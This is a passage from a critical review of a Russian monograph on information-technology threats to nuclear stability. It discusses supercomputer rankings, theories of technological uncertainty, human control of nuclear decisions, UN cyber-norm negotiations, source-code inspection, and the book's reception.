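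Russia came 19th of the 28 countries in that month's TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest supercomputers. The faster of its two machines on the list, Christofari, which a Sberbank subsidiary had built with the American company NVIDIA, reached about 6.7 petaflops. Stefanovich notes that no Russian military supercomputers appeared in the ranking, so the figures do not measure the country's military capacity. The nuclear center at Sarov had aimed for a thousand petaflops, or one exaflop, by about 2020, but had not disclosed what its machines achieved.

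He also writes that China had both the most supercomputers and the greatest total computing power. China did have the most machines, but the United States had more total computing power, with 644 petaflops to China's 565, according to TOP500 (2020). By June 2026 China had lost its lead in the number of machines, according to *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

| Country | Systems, June 2020 | Total petaflops, June 2020 | Systems, June 2026 |
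|---|---|---|---|
| China | 226 | 565 | 30 |
| United States | 114 | 644 | 162 |
| Japan | 30 | 530 | 44 |

China nevertheless has the fastest machine on the latest list, published in November (TOP500, 2026). LineShine, in Shenzhen, kept first place with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of El Capitan, which belongs to an American nuclear weapons laboratory. LineShine entered the list only in June, and no other large Chinese system has joined it. The ranking includes only machines whose results are known, so it cannot show how much computing power a secretive government has.

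The size of a lead also depends on the benchmark. LineShine is 5.3 times as fast as Fugaku was in June 2020 on the standard benchmark, but only 1.6 times as fast (22 petaflops to 13.4) on another that TOP500 also reports. A government that used such rankings to decide whether it was falling dangerously behind could reach very different answers depending on the benchmark it chose.

Stefanovich proposes including Russia's military supercomputers in domestic rankings. He expects this to give experts better estimates and improve the country's image. It could also make the fears described in the introduction less likely to be based on guesswork, although openness would not reassure a government that turned out to be far behind.

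### Does the kind of technology matter?

Much of the monograph's case depends on particular features of ICT, such as the ease of deceiving a sensor or the difficulty of tracing an attack. By contrast, Istomin (2022) argues in *Innovation Mirage* that new weapons make military clashes more likely for reasons that have little to do with the characteristics of each technology. The Russian original of his paper appeared in December 2020, the same year as the monograph's first edition.

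In Istomin's theory of technological uncertainty, new weapons lead governments to different conclusions about who is stronger, raise exaggerated hopes that better weapons can make up for smaller numbers, and create alarm that an opportunity is closing or a vulnerability growing. He presents the theory as an alternative to the idea of an offense-defense balance, in which the risk of war depends on whether technology favors attack or defense.

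He tests it on military clashes in Europe from the late 18th to the mid-20th century and on Cold War crises between the superpowers. He reports that every large-scale clash followed significant technological change, while periods of peace coincided with technological stagnation. But weapons changed often over this period, so the result depends heavily on which changes count as significant. Governments that expect a war also invest in new weapons, which could produce the same sequence even if the weapons did not cause the war.

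Istomin's theory suits the supercomputer argument well, because the temptation to strike comes from what each side believes about a gap it cannot measure properly. The theory is more useful for explaining why leaders choose to fight than for explaining automated retaliation, which could start a war without such a choice. A false-data attack could trigger a launch even if both governments agreed about the balance of power, and its success would depend on how the sensors and software worked. Stefanovich's account is more useful for explaining how such a war could begin.

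They also lead to different remedies. Stefanovich's analysis suggests protecting data and making sure people can still question it. Istomin sees the danger as greatest when several uncertain technologies arrive together, so more time between them could reduce it. He is somewhat reassured that the new weapons of the 2010s and 2020s are at different stages of development.

### Stefanovich's later view and human control

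In the 2025 article on disruptive technologies, Stefanovich comes closer to Istomin's position. He writes that such technologies cannot be classed strictly as stabilizing or destabilizing, because their effect depends on how countries use them and how opponents respond. In his view, the perceived scale of a threat is crucial. He is less even-handed about particular countries. He finds that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilizing than destabilizing, while American missile defenses prompted new Russian weapons.

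He writes more hopefully about AI than in the monograph. He expects it to improve the analysis of data from satellites, radars and early warning systems, and thinks its main role may be in logistics. He also expects wider use of language models and image generators to teach people what the technology cannot do. He no longer discusses automated nuclear retaliation or calls false-data attacks the key threat, though he still considers strikes on nuclear command systems the greatest danger in space and cyberspace. He lists almost the same uses for supercomputers but drops the argument that a lag in supercomputers could lead to war.

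By then, several nuclear powers had made statements about human control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear deterrence principles, issued the same month, leave that decision to the president.

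Stefanovich criticizes the United States for trying to impose its views on "meaningful human control" in such a sensitive area. He finds this rather cynical because American commanders want AI in nuclear command. He also notes that Anduril is to supply software that processes data from military satellites, including those used for early warning. But the two positions are compatible, because a government can use AI to process data and still leave the launch decision to a person.

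Stefanovich's account of officers who depend on machine advice supports a stronger objection to promises that cover only the final decision, like that of Biden and Xi. Under such a promise, a person could give an order that software had in effect already chosen. The 2022 commitment also covers the actions that inform the decision, but it does not specify how much an officer must be able to check. In a footnote to the 2025 article, he cites Israel's use of the Lavender software to designate targets in Gaza as an example of people approving a machine's suggestions.

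He considers a ban on all autonomy in weapons unrealistic. Instead, he asks for some transparency about the steps between operator and weapon, and about how officers use decision-support software in early warning. Such procedures would suit the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in November 2026, but a government that explained them in detail might also show an attacker which data to falsify.

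## What the authors recommend, what came of it and how experts received it

Most of the remedies in the 2023 edition require agreement between governments. Romashkina and colleagues address them to the United Nations, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes (the P5), and Russia. Markov adds a proposal for software companies and the laboratories that test their products.

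### Controls at the UN and among the nuclear powers

For the UN, the authors outline a regime to control what they call ICT weapons. It could include:

- specific measures to build confidence and security;
- a ban on ICT attacks against certain targets, especially nuclear ones;
- limits on offensive capabilities, or their renunciation;
- controls on the spread of ICT weapons;
- international norms for preventing and ending conflicts in cyberspace;
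- a convention against the malicious use of ICT in the field of nuclear weapons.

The conclusion lists the recommendations without draft clauses or an order of priority. Romashkina's chapter on diplomacy gives examples of what the first could involve, such as states voluntarily exchanging their national strategies or notifying a country before taking countermeasures against it.

Stefanovich's proposals for the P5 are more modest. The five could jointly state that they understand the possible consequences of interfering with nuclear command systems and want to avoid anything another member might interpret as such interference. They could also discuss how to trace attacks and how to take a captured cyber weapon apart. He suggests that they avoid weapons and statements that suggest an attempt to prevent retaliation, and explain the purpose of any weapon that worries another member. He thinks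 it naive to expect a quick breakthrough, because accusations of espionage and election meddling have made the subject toxic. But armed forces now treat cyberspace as a domain of operations, which he expects to help because governments already have confidence-building measures for the older domains.

In the conclusion, the authors go further and call on foreign ministries to agree on lists of critical nuclear infrastructure. States would treat any attempt to affect a listed item through ICT as an attempted disarming strike, an attack meant to disable a country's nuclear forces before it can use them. The authors also want a section on ICT threats in the glossary of nuclear terms that the P5 agreed to refine in 2016. Agreeing on definitions would be the easiest of these steps, but it would not restrain anyone.

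The P5 leaders issued a joint statement in January 2022 affirming that nobody can win a nuclear war, but it did not mention computer attacks.

### The dispute over new law

Russia's 1998 initiative led to a series of UN expert groups. The first failed in 2005. A later group's 2013 report recommended voluntary confidence-building measures, but Russia could not persuade the group that ICT needed additional law. In 2015, experts from 20 countries agreed on voluntary norms under which a state should not knowingly let others use its territory to commit wrongful acts through ICT, and should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of its legal obligations.

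The next group, with 25 members, broke down in June 2017. Romashkina writes that a main reason, perhaps the main one, was a dispute between Russia and the United States over the right of self-defense against cyberattacks. Some governments, notably Cuba's, held that a cyberattack is not an armed attack and so cannot justify a military response. In 2018 the General Assembly set up the two parallel bodies, an expert group and a working group that any state could join. Both reached consensus in 2021, and that December the Assembly adopted a joint Russian-American resolution.

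A second open working group continued despite the breakdown in relations over Ukraine. In July 2025 it agreed by consensus to create a permanent UN forum on the subject, due to begin work in 2026. The forum gives states a regular place to negotiate, but it also works by consensus, so any government can block a binding treaty.

Western governments maintain that existing international law is sufficient. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force whatever the weapon, and the laws of war protect civilians from cyberattacks as they do from bombs. In this view, the problem is that states break the law, and a new treaty could imply that cyberattacks were lawful before it. Romashkina adds that Washington wants more practical experience with incidents before anyone drafts new rules. Russia replies that prevention cannot wait. It also has a point about gaps in existing law, since governments still disagree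 about when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack and how much evidence a state should have before it responds.

Shitkov and colleagues blame the stalemate on the West. They write that Russia presented a concept for a convention in 2011 and an updated one in 2021, but the United States and its allies would not support it. In their view, Washington avoids binding commitments because it wants no limits on its own propaganda. Their better evidence is that in June 2022 the head of US Cyber Command said his forces had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine. They do not mention Russia's own operations, such as the attack on the Viasat satellite network in February 2022, which the European Union, Britain and the United States attributed to Moscow. Western governments also have a reason to oppose the Russian texts that has little to do with military freedom. The code of conduct that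 Russia and its partners proposed in 2015 would forbid using ICT to undermine another country's "political, economic and social stability", and a government could apply that phrase to foreign journalism.

Russian specialists sometimes disagree about what the UN has achieved. The 2021 expert report says that the voluntary norms and existing international law stand alongside each other. Romashkina reports that Russia values this statement as recognition that cyberspace differs from traditional spaces. Shitkov and colleagues find the statement debatable because they think the norms only spell out what existing law already requires, which is closer to the Western position.

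| Proposal in the 2023 edition | Closest result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidence-building measures | UN directory of national contact points, launched in 2024 |
| Ban on attacking certain targets | Voluntary norm on critical infrastructure (2015) |
| Limits on offensive capabilities | No agreement |
| Controls on the spread of ICT weapons | Voluntary norm against spreading malicious tools (2015) |
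| Norms for preventing and ending conflicts | Voluntary norms, reaffirmed in 2021; permanent forum |
| Convention on ICT and nuclear weapons | No agreement |

The 2015 norms predate both editions, and there is no sign that the monograph influenced the later decisions. The only global treaty to emerge from a Russian initiative in this period is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Many Western states had voted against opening the talks, although Western governments had been willing to discuss crime from the start.

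### Could the bans work?

Romashkina criticizes NATO's decision that a cyberattack can trigger collective defense and cites Israel's airstrike in Gaza as proof that military responses to cyberattacks are no longer hypothetical. She also reports Russia's view that states should not name the source of a cyber threat without evidence. Yet the conclusion recommends that states treat interference with a listed nuclear site as an attempted disarming strike, and it does not mention evidence.

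The two positions are partly compatible, because an agreed list would give everyone fair warning and cover only a few targets, whereas NATO adopted its broad policy alone. But a government that believes a disarming strike has begun may have only minutes to respond, and investigators usually need far longer to trace an attack. The lists would also increase the danger in Stefanovich's spying example. If any attempt to affect a listed computer counts as a disarming strike, a victim that cannot tell spying from sabotage has a formal reason to assume that such a strike has begun.

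His idea of a joint statement avoids much of this difficulty. It would discourage spying as well as sabotage, because either might look like interference, and it would not commit anyone to a particular response.

Drawing up the lists would be difficult too. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them, so even hostile states can exchange such information. But their agreement covers facilities such as reactors and enrichment plants, while a list of the computers and links that control nuclear weapons would show an attacker where to look. A shorter list that named only whole systems, such as "early warning satellites", would reveal less but leave more room for argument about what it covered.

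The unsigned introduction to the 2023 edition says that the problems of verifying limits on cyber weapons "may seem insoluble" at present. Its only answer is that crises have often led to agreements. Limits on offensive cyber capabilities look close to unverifiable. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a cyber weapon consists of code and knowledge of a flaw, which its owner can copy in seconds and hide anywhere. Showing the weapon to an inspector could also make it useless, because the other side would fix the flaw.

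A ban on attacking particular targets is more practical because nobody has to inspect an arsenal and the victim may find traces of a violation. A ban on attacking nuclear command systems would matter most for preventing nuclear war, but its violations would be the least likely to become public. A country that found an intruder in its system might keep quiet, because a complaint would reveal the weakness and how it had detected the intruder.

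Controls on the spread of cyber weapons face a different problem, because a treaty cannot make a software flaw secret again once it has leaked. Markov's account of the 2017 WannaCry attack illustrates this. The program exploited a Windows flaw from a leaked collection of the US National Security Agency. Markov writes that it encrypted data on 500,000 computers in two weeks and that the Russian Foreign Ministry was among the victims. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, so many of the victims could have protected themselves by installing it.

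### A Russian strategy and Russian machines

Romashkina wants the Russian government to write an Information Security Strategy. Russia already has a doctrine on the subject, but she regards a doctrine as a set of guiding principles. A strategy would add a main goal, stages, measurable targets, funding and a system for monitoring results. The problems she wants it to address include ambiguous laws, a shortage of specialists and the unregulated use of large collections of personal data. She does not propose targets or costs. Russia approved new principles on international information security in April 2021 and a new National Security Strategy that July, but in 2023 she was still calling for a separate information security strategy.

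She also wants Russia to have a "complete technological chain, from the processor to the final software". Stefanovich thinks nuclear forces should use only national equipment and programs, as incompatible as possible with international standards. Attackers would then find it harder to study the equipment in advance. But fewer outsiders would examine it for mistakes, so Russian engineers would have to find more of the flaws themselves.

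The chapter on supercomputers shows how far Russia was from this goal. The first supercomputer with Russian processors, built in 2019, had a capacity of 75 teraflops. The Christofari supercomputer, built with NVIDIA, was about 90 times as fast. Every machine in the ranking of the 50 most powerful computers in Russia and its neighbors used Intel processors.

Markov, by contrast, accepts that bans on foreign software may be justified in some circumstances but considers them unconstructive because they keep countries from cooperating against criminal hackers. He wants Russian and international standards to converge. His aim and Romashkina's are compatible if Russia isolates its nuclear forces and opens its civilian market, but her complete chain seems to cover both the forces and the market.

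### Inspecting source code in a sealed room

Markov proposes letting a foreign laboratory examine a program's source code without taking possession of it. The inspectors would work in a closed room on the developer's premises, under the control of the developer's security staff. They would build the program from its source, record checksums (short codes that change if anyone alters a file) and carry out checks agreed in advance. They could not take out any data or communicate with the outside without permission. If they found a flaw, the developer could repair it and approve the report, or block the report and go without a certificate. A confidentiality agreement with penalties would bind the laboratory.

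He cites two precedents: Microsoft has opened its code to more than 30 countries, including Russia, and the Russian company Kaspersky Lab offered to do the same in the United States. His main example of an obstacle is an American defense law for 2019, which he says bars the Pentagon from using American products if their makers have shown the source code abroad within the past five years. This overstates the law, which requires suppliers to disclose such reviews and lets the Pentagon set conditions when it sees a risk.

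The sealed room protects a company's intellectual property fairly well, but it protects less well against a hostile government. An inspector can remember a flaw without taking any data out of the room, and a confidentiality agreement is little use against an intelligence service. The option to block a report is another weakness, because a developer who gives up the certificate can go on selling the faulty product elsewhere, even though Markov lists the mandatory repair of flaws among the method's advantages.

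An inspection also covers only one version of a program. In the ShadowHammer operation, which Markov describes, attackers targeted a selected group of users by inserting malware into a genuine update tool from the computer maker ASUS. To stop an attack like that, laboratories would have to examine every update, and customers would have to compare checksums each time.

Testers also could not make the source code unnecessary by trying every possible input. At one check per second, a full test of Markov's routine for multiplying two 32-bit numbers would take about 585 billion years. A computer checking a billion pairs a second would take 585 years, and a thousand such computers would take seven months. But a third 32-bit input would multiply the work by 4.3 billion, so even those thousand computers would need about 2.5 billion years. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs at once, but Markov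 notes that somebody must first specify correctly what the program is supposed to do.

This is why he relies heavily on experts who read the code. He also says that an operating system can contain tens of millions of logical branches, far more than a human programmer or tester can grasp. AI now offers a way around that limit. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found most of the flaws the organizers had planted in open-source programs, as well as 18 real ones. AI models have become much more capable since then.

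These advances weaken Markov's conclusion that the quality of a check depends mainly on the skill of the human expert. People still have to judge which flaws matter and whether a repair is safe, but they no longer have to do all the searching. His case for access to source code is less affected, since the systems in the contest also worked from source code. The advances also make the sealed room riskier for the developer, because an inspector with a capable AI model could find in a day flaws that a team might once have missed in a month, and could choose not to report some of them. The two sides would have to agree on which model to allow into the room and who controls its records.

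Faster discovery of flaws also makes Markov's advice about well-managed companies more important. An attacker needs only one flaw, so a developer has to repair all the serious ones and get the repairs to users. His proposed changes to the UN norms partly reflect this, as they would require states to deal with threats from software flaws "in a timely manner". They would also extend the norm on secure supply chains to services and suppliers. Neither change mentions source code, although he considers access to it indispensable.

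### Reception

The most substantial criticism of the monograph is in Arbatov's foreword. He doubts that states will soon agree on specific limits, and writes that the UN report of March 2021 contains general provisions for voluntary use and is "very far" from what states tacitly do. He currently sees no direct connection between ICT threats and arms control, and no way yet to extend arms control to cyber weapons, which casts doubt on the monograph's main proposal. He also warns that propaganda goals affect the initiatives of all sides. He gives priority to traditional arms control because he thinks abandoning limits on nuclear weapons would rule out constructive cooperation on information warfare. He still wants diplomats and experts to keep talking, and says the book gives specialists much to think about.

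The 2023 edition prints the names and degrees of its two official reviewers, Turko and Petrenko, but not their comments, so readers can infer little from their approval about which arguments the reviewers found convincing.

The only known independent review is PIR Center's *United Nations VS Hackers*, published in April 2024. It is approving and mostly descriptive. The reviewer praises the clear explanations of attacks and countermeasures, and the attention to strategic weapons, which other researchers sometimes neglect. The reviewer recommends the UN proposals to specialists but does not discuss whether states could verify or would accept them. The review also omits confidence-building measures, probably the most achievable item on the list.

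PIR Center also praises the book's "up-to-date statistics", particularly those from the MITRE database of software flaws, but Markov's count of the database's entries was out of date. His figure of more than 110,000 dates from about 2019, and the database had passed 200,000 by the time of the review.

There is no known independent review of the 2020 edition, nor any known substantial discussion of it by other Russian scholars. Shitkov and colleagues, who write about the same UN negotiations, list neither edition in their bibliography. Karasev's 2020 article shows that the subject attracted attention in Russia, but he was working in parallel and does not assess the book.

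Much of the visible follow-up to the book comes from its own authors. The abstract of a 2023 article by Romashkina on controlling cyber weapons repeats, almost word for word, the book's warning that information wars could become the "detonator" of a conflict between states. She also wrote on the subject for the Stimson Center, and IMEMO's *Article by Natalia Romashkina in the “International Affairs” magazine* (2024) announced another piece, on resuming the dialogue on strategic stability. These publications brought the argument to new readers, including diplomats and Americans, but they do not show that other experts accepted it.
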